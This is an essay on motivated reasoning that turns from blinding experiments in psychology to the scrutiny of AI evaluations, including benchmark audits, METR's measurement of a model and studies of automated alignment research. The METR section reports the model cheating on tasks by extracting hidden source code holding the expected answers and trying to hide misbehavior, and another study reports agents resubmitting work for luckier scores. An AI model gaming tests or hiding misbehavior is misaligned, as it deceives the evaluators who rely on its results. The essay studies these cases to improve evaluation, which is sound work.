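The second experiment also had no group that did neither writing task. Criticizing their own party may have made people unusually open-minded, rather than criticizing the other party making them closed-minded. Kim's first experiment helps address this, because its participants did no writing task and also moved towards unwelcome evidence, although they took part two years earlier.

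Kim also simulated the responses of unbiased Bayesians, which closely matched people's answers in the calm condition but not in the hostile ones. The simulation has to assume how much weight readers should have given the evidence. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is a better test because it doesn't need that assumption.

Merola designed an experiment to vary motives without mentioning politics. More than 2,000 Americans answered questions about their beliefs, and about a week later some heard that they had done well or badly, or that their answers were similar to or different from other people's. These messages, which were often false, were meant to change how much people needed to feel good about themselves or to belong, two needs that might make someone cling to a party's beliefs. Participants then received true-or-false signals about political facts, as in Hill's design.

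Giving people feedback on their performance avoids political information, but the feedback is still informative. Someone who hears that she did badly has reason to trust her own knowledge less, and so to move further towards new evidence, whatever she wants to be true. A difference in how people respond to welcome and unwelcome evidence would point more clearly to the influence of wishes than a difference in how much they learn overall, because honest doubt about one's own knowledge should affect responses to both kinds of evidence.

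### Judging a method before learning the result

Experiments can also use timing by asking people to judge a study's method before they know its result. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, did this in four experiments with 4,010 people. Everyone in a given comparison read about the same study with the same result, but some judged its method with the result hidden and others with it shown. The design was partly a response to critics of Ditto's earlier review, which had relied on experiments with outcome switching and party cues.

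Celniker's doctoral dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), describes the experiments in detail. The first used a study similar to one in the death penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues. The study compared ten pairs of neighboring states and found that the state with the death penalty had the lower murder rate in eight of them. Participants rated the study's methods, including whether ten pairs were enough and whether murder rates are a good measure of violent crime. Half gave these ratings before they saw the result and half afterwards.

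Ratings given with the result hidden provide a baseline, since neither hopes nor expectations about the result can have influenced them. They also show whether the two sides prefer different methods, a possibility that Gerber and Green had raised. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty gave almost the same ratings when the result was hidden. If supporters had liked comparisons between states more than opponents did, they would have rated the study higher even without knowing its result, and Celniker could have adjusted for the difference.

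The second experiment was about trigger warnings, which tell people that they are about to see distressing material. Participants read about a real experiment with 462 students, in which the warnings seemed to increase anxiety instead of reducing it. After exclusions, the two experiments had 466 and 463 participants. The table shows how much the average rating of the method changed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with each additional point on a seven-point scale of prior opinion:

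| | Result hidden | Result shown |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the death penalty | -0.02 | +0.26 |
| Belief that the death penalty deters crime | -0.03 | +0.29 |
| Support for trigger warnings | +0.02 | -0.13 |

Prior opinions affected ratings only when people knew the result. The effect was moderate for the death penalty and small for trigger warnings. Celniker estimates that the interaction between support and seeing the result explained about 7% of the remaining variation in ratings in the first experiment and 1% in the second.

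Most of the bias came from people who disliked the result. Those well below average in their support for the death penalty rated the method 0.93 points lower if they had seen the result than if they had not, a drop of nearly one standard deviation. Those well above average rated it only 0.16 points higher, a difference that could have been chance. Celniker reports that across all four experiments, people generally marked down studies they disliked by more than they marked up studies they liked.

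### Whether blinding removes priors as well as wishes

Hiding a study's result prevents people from using it to judge the study, so it removes the influence of both their prior beliefs about the result and their wishes. The believer and the sceptic in the earlier example would agree about the study's soundness while the result was hidden and disagree widely once they saw it, even though neither wished for a particular result or made a mistake.

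Baron and Jost argue that a person who is confident of her beliefs can reasonably think less of a study that contradicts them. Celniker replies that this holds, at most, for someone who is completely certain. If anyone else reasoned this way, he says, no evidence could correct their false beliefs. He also argues that his questions were too specific for this defense to work. Someone might reasonably doubt a surprising study as a whole, but whether ten pairs of states are a large enough sample does not depend on what the study found.

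The reply is right about sample size but too strong as a general rule, since the sceptic could reasonably think worse of the study because of its result and still learn from it. A reader can already see features such as the number of states, so the result gives her no new information about them. But it can be evidence about features she can't see, such as whether the researchers made mistakes in collecting the data.

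Celniker's questions included both kinds. One asked how well the researchers had measured violent crime, and another asked how valid the results would be. He averaged all the answers because they were closely related (the usual measure of internal consistency was 0.89). Since the questions were about different things, this suggests that people formed a general impression of the study that influenced every answer. Analyzing each question separately would reveal more. If seeing the result changed people's opinion of the sample size as much as their opinion of hidden qualities, they made an error that no honest prior could justify, though it would still be unclear whether a wish had caused it.

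A later part of the experiment is harder to defend as honest use of a prior. After rating the method, the blinded participants saw the result, and everyone then rated the study's credibility. Both groups now had the same information, and the order in which they learned it should not affect a Bayesian's opinion of the study. But people who opposed the death penalty found the study 0.40 points less credible if they had rated its method after seeing the result. In the trigger warning experiment, the corresponding difference was 0.19 points and could have been due to chance.

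This gap shows that the timing of people's judgments about the method affected their final view of the study, but it does not show which group was mistaken. Unblinded participants may have marked the study down too far, or blinded participants may have kept their earlier ratings to seem consistent, even where the result gave them good reason to reconsider. Blinding did not remove the influence of prior opinions on credibility. Each additional point of support for the death penalty still raised credibility by 0.09 points in the blinded group, compared with 0.22 in the unblinded group. We should expect some remaining influence if people use their priors honestly once they know the result.

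### Separating preferences from priors

Because blinding alone cannot separate the two causes, Celniker and Ditto also measured them. They asked people whether they supported a policy, as a measure of preference, and whether they thought it worked, as a measure of prior belief. They then estimated how much each influenced the unblinded ratings, holding the other constant. In the last experiment, they instead measured feelings about the two parties and beliefs about partisan bias. They conclude from the four experiments together that preferences and prior beliefs each biased people's judgments independently.

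The first two experiments gave different results. When Celniker analyzed both measures together in the death penalty experiment, belief that the death penalty deters crime clearly predicted bias, while the evidence for a separate effect of support for it fell just short of the usual standard (p = 0.063). In the trigger warning experiment, support for the warnings predicted bias, but belief that they work did not.

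The two measures were hard to separate because they were highly correlated (0.72 for the death penalty). If the single question about deterrence had a reliability of 0.7, the earlier formula for imperfect measures implies that about 62% of the apparent effect of support would remain after controlling for that question, even if support had no effect of its own. (The formula uses the correlation with people's true beliefs, which would be about 0.86 here because random error in the answers lowers the observed correlation.) An apparently independent effect of preference could therefore be the effect of a badly measured prior, and the reverse is equally possible.

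The trigger warning experiment is harder to explain in this way. If prior beliefs about effectiveness caused the bias and support was only a proxy for them, answers about effectiveness should usually have predicted bias better than answers about support. They predicted it worse. This is some evidence that the bias came from wishes, although the effect was small and a single experiment could have produced this pattern by chance.

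Celniker points out that researchers can measure bias without separating feelings from expectations, because either can make a person judge a method unfairly. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much people's judgments depend on results they should ignore. But a gap between blinded and unblinded ratings is then not, by itself, evidence of motivated reasoning, if that means reasoning driven by a wish for a particular conclusion.

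Combining blinding with randomly assigned sides would give a cleaner test. An experimenter could choose a claim that participants know nothing about, tell half of them to argue for it and half against it, and have them rate the method of a relevant study with its result either hidden or shown. Both sides would have the same expectations on average. If they agreed about the method when the result was hidden but disagreed when it was shown, a difference in priors could not explain the disagreement.

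## How the same problem arises in reviews of AI systems

People who review AI systems aren't assigned to a side at random. Company employees, outside testers and academic critics all have beliefs about what a result should be, and most have something to gain or lose from it. In several reviews from 2026, reviewers checked some evidence harder than the rest, and either an honest reason or a stake in the result could explain why.

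### What reviewers stand to gain and lose

Suppose an employee of an AI company reads a report that the company's new model is dangerous. If she wrongly accepts the report, the company delays a release and loses revenue, perhaps to a competitor. If she wrongly dismisses it, the company releases a dangerous model, and much of the harm falls on people outside the company. She may demand a lot of evidence because she gives more weight to the company's losses than to the public's. Her scrutiny is then stakes-driven, and her beliefs about the model may be honest. Enough evidence about the model would satisfy her, but so might an argument about whose losses should count.

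Critics have interests too. Someone with a reputation for finding dangers may gain attention, funding and influence by finding another, and someone who has publicly predicted a danger would rather not be wrong. Either might accept weak evidence of danger or look too hard for faults in evidence of safety. But missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm, so even a reviewer with no such interest has good reason to examine reassuring evidence closely.

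A reviewer's interest in the outcome shows only that they could have wished for a particular result. To find out whether that wish affected the review, we would need to know what the reviewer believed beforehand, which mistakes they were trying to avoid, and how they treated similar evidence that pointed the other way.

### Checking the problems that models failed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An AI model reads each problem's description and writes a fix, which counts as correct only if it passes tests the model cannot see. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the benchmark.

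In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%), most commonly tests that checked for unnecessary details. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation". The problem description did not mention that name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

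OpenAI had an honest reason to look among the failures, because tests that reject correct answers cause failures. But tests that accept wrong answers cause successes, so an audit of failures will mostly miss them. Suppose that 50 of the 500 problems have tests so strict that no model passes, another 50 have tests so lax that every model passes, and a model can solve 80% of the other 400. The model will score 74% on all 500 problems, and 80% if an auditor removes both kinds of flawed problem. If she finds and removes only the ones with strict tests, it will score 82%, which is too high even though every flaw she found was real.

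After its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, rather than claiming a higher score. It also investigated whether models had seen the answers during training, which would make scores too high. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, all of them could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI therefore looked for errors that made scores too high as well as too low, although it did not give the problems that models solved the same review by engineers.

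A company that sells coding models has a commercial interest in showing that a stalled score is due to flaws in the benchmark. But OpenAI also had a safety reason to audit the failures. It uses measurements of coding ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A benchmark that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, which may lead the company to take too few precautions.

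Engineers could check whether the uneven checking distorted the result by reviewing a random sample of solved problems mixed in with the failed ones, without knowing which were which. OpenAI's original review of the benchmark in 2024 can't serve as the comparison, because only three experts looked at each problem. If each reviewer had an independent 20% chance of noticing a flaw, three would catch it 49% of the time and six would catch it 74% of the time. A dated plan for the audit would be better evidence of motive, especially if it covered why OpenAI chose the failures and whether it would have done an audit if scores had kept rising.

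OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. According to the AI news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks. This is some evidence that OpenAI was willing to criticize a benchmark it had endorsed. But the flaws again included overly strict tests, so the same commercial interest could have influenced this audit too.

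### Checking the tasks that a model passed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had the opposite problem in June 2026, when it had to decide which of a model's successes to believe. METR (2026) was trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

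| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually uses the first method, which counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. Looking for cheating can then only lower the estimate, because a failed attempt counts as a failure whether or not the model cheated. If a model cheats often, testers have good reason to suspect its successes. But none of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, as it might have. When METR excluded these attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

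It isn't obvious whether OpenAI would have wanted a high number or a low one. A high number would help sell the model, but a model that could automate AI research would reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach that level.

METR also faced possible pressures in both directions. It tested the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information and did not change any conclusions because of it. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same notice, so OpenAI did not introduce the condition in response to this result. As an organization that looks for dangerous capabilities, METR could also gain attention by announcing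 a time horizon of 270 hours. It published that figure but said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* confirms that METR normally counts cheating as failure, and notes that the resulting figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A usual rule makes it harder to choose a method because of the answer it gives, and publishing the alternatives lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the rule. But the rule doesn't determine how hard METR's staff look for cheating. If they read one model's transcripts more closely than another's, they will catch more of its cheating and give it a lower score. METR could address this by recording how many transcripts staff read for each model and whether they knew how each decision would affect the estimate. It could also close the loopholes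 and run the tasks again to see what the model can do without cheating.

Because the measurement was so uncertain, METR relied mainly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. Giving a prior this much weight can be reasonable. Suppose a reader expected a time horizon of about 16 hours and was 95% sure that it was between 8 and 32. She then sees the estimate of 71 hours. By Gerber and Green's formula, applied to the logarithms of the hours, she should move only to about 20 hours, even if the estimate were as precise above 71 hours as it was below. But the accuracy of her answer then depends heavily on her prior, and if the model really had broken the trend, she would be slow to notice.

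METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior too. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. This is evidence against the suspicion that METR simply wanted to be reassured, because someone determined to be reassured would have found both outcomes reassuring, which would violate Bayes' rule.

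### A welcome result about automated research

Many people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, hope that AI agents will do much of the work. The blog post *Alignment is not solved* argues that automating the engineering alone would let researchers get far more done, even if AI models never develop good judgement about what to study. A reader who agrees will expect and welcome evidence that automated research works.

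In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on benchmarks and tried to improve them for up to 48 hours. The top-scoring methods also reduced all ten kinds of misbehavior on benchmarks that the agents had not seen. On the seven kinds for which human safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best methods scored higher than the best human ideas.

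Chen and colleagues checked more rigorously for cheating than for harmful side effects. They monitored 1,601 methods for cheating and flagged 39, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. For side effects, they rejected a method only if the retrained model's 95% interval on one of three tests of general ability fell entirely below the original model's. The tests were so short that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass.

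All ten of the best methods lowered the score on the test of how well models follow instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop passed the check because it could have been chance, but ten drops out of ten are harder to dismiss. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would drop about once in 1,000 times. The results were not fully independent, because the ten methods used only five original models, but even five independent drops out of five would happen only about 3% of the time.

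Chen and colleagues report these drops themselves, and say their check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Other descriptions of the result are less careful. The abstract of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says the methods work "while preserving general capability", and a public summary by Anthropic says they do so "without degrading capabilities".

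A lenient check makes sense when searching for promising ideas. The agents submitted many methods, so the check had to be quick, and a stricter one using such short tests would have rejected good methods by chance. A lenient check makes less sense as support for a claim that the methods have no side effects. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident that a model is safe. Wrongly accepting a welcome result could then be the more harmful mistake, which is a reason to check welcome results more strictly than unwelcome ones.

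In the version on Anthropic's website, Chen and colleagues answer that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Using a benchmark leaves less room for wishful judgement, but people still chose the benchmarks and decided how large a drop in ability to tolerate.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that Claude can do research. Chen did the work in a fellowship program run by Anthropic, which employs Kirchner. Claude models monitored the agents for cheating and judged the final audits of the retrained models. None of this shows that a wish affected the result. Chen and colleagues also point out a weakness in their comparison with human researchers. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best score would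 be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but some of this difference must come from the number of attempts.

Two further tests would help settle whether the lenient check was a sensible shortcut or made it too easy to accept a welcome conclusion. The researchers could decide in advance how large a drop in ability would count as harm, then give the ten winning methods much longer ability tests. They could also give human researchers as many attempts as the agents had.

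### An unwelcome result about automated research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent that also used Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for running the model. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

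The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had spent months answering the same questions themselves, which made them unusually well qualified to spot mistakes. It also gave them a personal stake, since their own work might seem less impressive if an agent could match it in six days. They may also have preferred their own approach. One reviewer, David Africa, remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he noted that he would leave this comment out of a real review.

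There is evidence that the rejections did not depend on such preferences. The agent had tried several ways of detecting when a particular kind of model becomes unreliable, and the other reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed that in his experience these methods do not work. He still gave the lower of the two scores, mainly because the agent had concluded from a few failed attempts that no such method could work. An AI reviewer with no rival paper to defend, which saw only the finished papers and the conference's review form, never recommended accepting either and raised many of the same objections. However, it never reviewed a good paper, so it might have rejected anything, and a different AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Some faults, such as exceeding the conference's nine-page limit, required no judgement.

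Expectations could also have affected the study. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators estimated the probability that an agent would write a paper its reviewers would accept, and their median estimate was 30%. The team might have checked a surprising success harder than it checked the failures. But Kirgis and colleagues did check the failures by giving the agents an extra day and by repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, in case the original setup was to blame. The second model failed in similar ways. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that this could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study.

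A fairer test of the reviewers would give experts a mix of papers by agents and by people on the same questions, without telling them which were which. The original authors could not be the reviewers, because they would recognize their own work. Ordinary conference reviewers might also be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. With only two agent-written papers, disagreement that large could easily hide a bias or create the appearance of one.

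The two studies are compatible, since Chen and colleagues gave their agents scores to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues asked theirs to decide what was worth finding out. A reader who hopes that automated research will succeed may object that Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers and did not hide who wrote them, but not mind that Claude models judged the audits in Chen and colleagues' study. A reader who hopes that it will fail may do the reverse. Someone with no hopes either way could react like either of these readers if she had already seen agents succeed or fail many times. All of these objections are fair, so we can infer little about a reader's motive from her complaints about one study unless we also know what she thought of the other.

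## How a review team could test its own doubt

A team that reviews AI safety findings can learn little about its members' motives from any one review, but it can learn more if it arranges its work so that its records separate the effects of prior beliefs, stakes and wishes. There seems to be no published experiment on whether human reviewers of AI safety findings doubt unwelcome results too much, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from tests of journal reviewers and of language models that act as judges. In 2022, Celniker knew of no research on how scientists' political beliefs affect their judgments of methods, even in science generally. A team would therefore have to adapt designs that researchers have tried mostly on students and members of the public.

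### Writing down expectations before the result

Suppose a team is about to test whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack without help. Before the test, each reviewer writes down the probability that the model can do this, the probability of an alarming report if it can, and the probability of an alarming report if it can't. One reviewer writes 20%, 80% and 10%. For her, an alarming report has a likelihood ratio of 8 and should raise her probability that the model can do this to 67%. A reassuring report has a ratio of 0.22 and should lower it to 5%.

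The report turns out to be alarming, and she now says 35%, which implies a ratio of about 2 instead of 8. If she found a fault in the method that she had not foreseen, she was right to lower the ratio, so the change alone doesn't show that a wish held her back. But she now has to name the fault, and her colleagues can ask whether she would have looked for it in a reassuring report.

A reviewer who hopes the model is safe could slant all of these numbers from the start, since a motive can shape both priors and likelihood ratios, as Kahan (2016) warns. But writing them down makes the slant less useful to her, because a test that gives many false alarms also provides weaker reassurance. If she claims that the test would raise an alarm for about half of all safe models, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, but the ratio for a reassuring report also weakens, from 0.22 to 0.4. To discount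 alarms and still get strong reassurance, she would have to claim something like a 99% chance of an alarm for dangerous models and a 90% chance for safe ones. The team could check that claim against the test's past alarm rate.

Experts can do this kind of exercise. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021) reports an experiment in which 1,096 psychologists read about studies that several laboratories were going to repeat. They estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. After seeing the new results, they changed their minds considerably, but less than they should have according to a Bayesian model, whether the results ought to have raised or lowered their confidence. They showed no sign of becoming more critical of a replication to protect what they already believed. A review team should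 likewise expect its members to change their minds too little after most results. A larger shortfall, measured in odds, after alarming results than after reassuring ones would be the warning sign.

### Hiding the conclusion, and reversing it

The team could also have its members judge each method before they see the results. Somebody outside the team would remove the results from each report, and the reviewers would answer specific questions about the method, such as whether the model had enough attempts at each task. They would then see the results and answer again, giving a reason for every change. They need to be able to change their answers because some faults only show up in the results. For example, a reviewer may not suspect that a model could copy a hidden answer until she reads that it did.

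After many reviews, the team could compare how far its ratings of method fell after alarming results with how far they fell after reassuring ones. A difference would show that conclusions were affecting judgments of method, but not whether expectations or wishes were responsible.

Leaving blinding to individual reviewers probably won't work. Celniker cites research in which people said they ought to avoid potentially biasing information, but seldom did when given the choice. He concludes that institutions must build blinding into their procedures. In his own experiments, blinding did not consistently make people revise their beliefs more after reading unwelcome studies. One explanation he suggests is that people who have judged a method while blinded feel they have shown their objectivity, and then dismiss the finding more freely. A team should therefore record its members' final beliefs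 as well as their ratings of the method.

Reversing the conclusion is easier with invented reports. A team could give half its members a report in which a model failed at a dangerous task and the other half the same report with the model succeeding. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a similar design for language models, in which a model reviews the same manuscript several times while only details about the authors change.

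As with any outcome switching, a reviewer who expects models of that size to fail has an honest reason to trust the report of failure more. She would find it harder to justify saying that thirty attempts were enough when the model failed but too few when it succeeded, unless she could explain why success needs more attempts to establish. (Sometimes it needs fewer, since one genuine success proves that a model can do something.)

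### Giving reviewers a side by chance

A review team could toss a coin to decide which members argue that a report is right and which argue that it is wrong. Because chance assigned the sides, a gap between the two groups' final probabilities that the report is right would measure the effect of arguing an assigned side. If the groups ended 10 percentage points apart, the team would know that even a temporary role with little at stake can move its members that far. The test would not measure how far their salaries, reputations or earlier predictions had already moved them.

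Assigned roles also ensure that someone looks for faults in welcome reports. But the roles can themselves bias people. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, this bias was smaller when people learned their side after reading the evidence. A team could assign sides after everyone has read the evidence and leave the final decision to someone who argued for neither side.

### Seeding reports with known flaws

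None of these checks shows whether a reviewer's doubts are correct, because nobody knows for certain which real reports are flawed. If the team invents the reports, it can decide in advance which ones are flawed.

Medical journals have tried this. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal asked 607 reviewers to assess three reports of clinical trials, after adding nine major errors. On average they found 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* adds that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and that they found about three errors in the one they reviewed best. Such tests are rare. The systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomized trials, only two of which used manuscripts in which the researchers had planted errors.

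Since every paper in the journal's experiment contained errors, the result doesn't show how often the reviewers would have condemned a sound paper. Reviewers who report few errors may be bad at noticing them or reluctant to complain. A test needs to include sound reports as well as flawed ones to tell these two explanations apart.

Suppose a team prepares 80 reports on AI models, 40 with reassuring conclusions and 40 with alarming ones, and puts a serious flaw in half of each kind. It tells a reviewer these proportions, and says that missing a flawed report and flagging a sound one are equally bad. Because half of each kind are flawed, she can no longer reason that an alarming report is more likely to be flawed just because it is alarming. Her answers are:

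| | Reassuring reports | Alarming reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports she flagged | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound reports she flagged | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

She was right about 30 of the 40 reports of each kind, so a team that counted only correct answers would see nothing wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of decisions under uncertainty, gives a more useful analysis. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) describes the theory's central distinction as between sensitivity and the setting of a criterion, or threshold.

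The model assumes that each report gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it is. Flawed reports give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and she flags any report whose impression is strong enough. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions of flawed and sound reports, in standard deviations. The threshold (c) is the point at which she starts flagging, measured from midway between those averages. If H is the share of flawed reports she flags and F the share of sound ones, then:

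d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A positive threshold means she is reluctant to flag, and a negative one means she flags readily.

Her sensitivity was about 1.53 for both kinds of report, so she was equally good at telling flawed reports from sound ones whatever they concluded. But her threshold was +0.51 for reassuring reports and −0.51 for alarming ones, which means she needed much less evidence of a flaw to call an alarming report flawed. If she had read alarming reports more carefully, her sensitivity should have been higher for them. Her extra scrutiny therefore looks like a demand for more evidence before accepting them rather than closer checking.

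The best threshold depends on how common flawed reports are and how much harm each mistake does:

best c = (1 / d′) × ln[(share sound / share flawed) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)]

When flawed and sound reports are equally common and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the logarithm is zero, so the best threshold is also zero. Her thresholds would have been right if 31% of the reassuring reports and 69% of the alarming ones had been flawed. The team had told her that half of each kind were flawed, so the difference between her thresholds was unjustified.

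It also barely reduced her accuracy. She made 10 mistakes in every 40 reports, compared with about 9 if both thresholds had been zero. It mainly changed which mistakes she made. She accepted 8 flawed reassuring reports but only 2 flawed alarming ones, and rejected 8 sound alarming reports but only 2 sound reassuring ones.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

In real reviews, the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose half of the reports are still flawed, but accepting a flawed reassuring report is five times as bad as flagging a sound one, because it could lead a company to release a dangerous model. The best threshold for reassuring reports then falls from zero to −1.05, and the reviewer should flag about 19 of the 20 flawed reports and 12 of the 20 sound ones.

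If a false flag counts as 1 penalty point and a missed flawed report as 5, her 8 misses and 2 false flags add up to 42 points. The best threshold would have reduced the total to about 16, and even applying her alarming-report threshold to the reassuring reports would have reduced it to 18. With these penalties, her threshold of +0.51 would make sense only if about 8% of reassuring reports were flawed.

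If dismissing a true alarm is five times as bad as believing a false one, the best threshold for alarming reports rises to +1.05. The reviewer should then flag only about 8 of the 20 flawed alarming reports and 1 of the 20 sound ones. Someone mainly worried about dangerous models should therefore flag reassuring reports more readily than alarming ones, but this reviewer did the opposite.

Her answers would make sense for someone who thought that delaying a safe model was about 2.2 times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. A company employee might think so, perhaps without having thought it through, and her scrutiny would then be stakes-driven. To prevent this, the team should score her by the weights it gives these two errors, not only tell her what they are, so that she has a reason to use them instead of her own.

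### What an unjustified threshold says about motive

The reviewer may have had reasons for doubt other than wanting the models to be safe. If the alarming reports she reads at work are more often flawed, she may have carried a sensible habit of doubting them into a test where it no longer applied. She may also not have believed what the team told her about the proportions.

People can adjust their thresholds to such information. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* reports two experiments, with 43 and 39 participants, in which people tried to detect faint physical sensations. They were more willing to say they had felt something when the experimenters told them a stimulus was likely. The average threshold moved by 0.21 in both experiments. But detecting a faint touch is much simpler than judging a report, and someone with years of experience may be slower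 to give up a habit.

The team could find out by changing the proportions, telling the reviewer that 20% of the reports were flawed in a second round and 80% in a third. If she understood and believed this, she should raise her thresholds for both kinds of report in the second round and lower them in the third. If she did so and the gap between her thresholds for reassuring and alarming reports stayed the same, disbelief in the stated proportions would be a poor explanation for the gap. A habit tied to alarming reports could still explain it.

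To isolate the effect of a wish, the team would have to give reviewers one. It could invent two companies with equally good records, randomly assign each reviewer to represent one, and offer a small bonus if that company's model passed the final review. If reviewers flagged alarming reports about their own company's model more readily than those about the other, neither prior beliefs nor habits could explain the difference. The bonus would also change the consequences of a mistake for reviewers, so the team should base it on somebody else's final decision and score reviewers only on accuracy. Even then, the experiment would show that a small invented interest can bias the team, but it wouldn't show that a real one already has.

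### Making the flaws fair

A flaw can weaken one conclusion without weakening the opposite one. If the test questions leaked into a model's training data, its high score may mean little, but a low score would be even more reassuring than it looked. A broken software tool can make a capable model fail, which weakens a reassuring report, but a model that succeeded despite the broken tool would be a stronger cause for alarm.

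The flaws a team plants in reports should matter whichever way the result points, such as results that do not match the underlying data, or a scoring program that marks answers at random. The team should write a reassuring and an alarming version of each report and randomly assign each reviewer one of the two. Otherwise, the flaws in one group of reports might simply be easier to spot.

Reviewers should also have to say what is wrong with a report, because the usual scoring counts it as a success when someone flags a flawed report for an imaginary problem. Asking how sure they are would help too. The formulas assume that impressions of sound and flawed reports vary by the same amount, and yes-or-no answers aren't enough to test that assumption.

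### How many reports a test needs

Eighty reports are enough to detect a threshold difference as large as the one in the example, but barely enough to measure it. Her thresholds differed by 1.03, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. Her two sensitivities were equal, but the interval for their difference runs from about −1.3 to +1.3, so the team could not rule out that she was much better at judging one kind of report.

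Narrowing that interval to half a point either way would take about 140 reports of each of the four kinds, or 560 in all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a threshold gap half as large as hers, the team would need about 60 of each kind. No one reviewer could read that many properly. Fourteen people could read 40 each, but the combined result would describe the team and might hide opposite biases among its members. If all the reviewers read the same reports, adding reviewers helps less than adding reports, because one confusing report can mislead everyone.

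People may also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. *The present and future of peer review* raises this problem for experiments in scientific publishing generally. A reviewer who knows that half the reports contain planted flaws will probably read more closely than usual. This should improve her scores on both reassuring and alarming reports, so the difference between the scores may be more trustworthy than either score alone. But if she guesses that the team is comparing the two kinds of report, she can deliberately even out her answers.

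The team could hide the test's purpose by varying other things, such as which laboratory wrote the report. Or, after getting everyone's general consent, it could mix a few invented reports into its normal work. This would be more realistic but dangerous, because someone might act on an invented finding about a real model. A person outside the review would have to keep a list of the invented reports and withdraw them before anyone made a decision. Flawed reports would also be rarer than in the test with 80, so the team would wait longer for a useful number of answers.

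### Scoring old doubts

The most direct way to test whether doubt is calibrated is to compare it with how the findings later hold up. For each finding, reviewers would write down the probability that it is wrong and what evidence would show that. If they didn't specify the evidence in advance, a reviewer who disliked a finding could later decide that an ambiguous result had refuted it.

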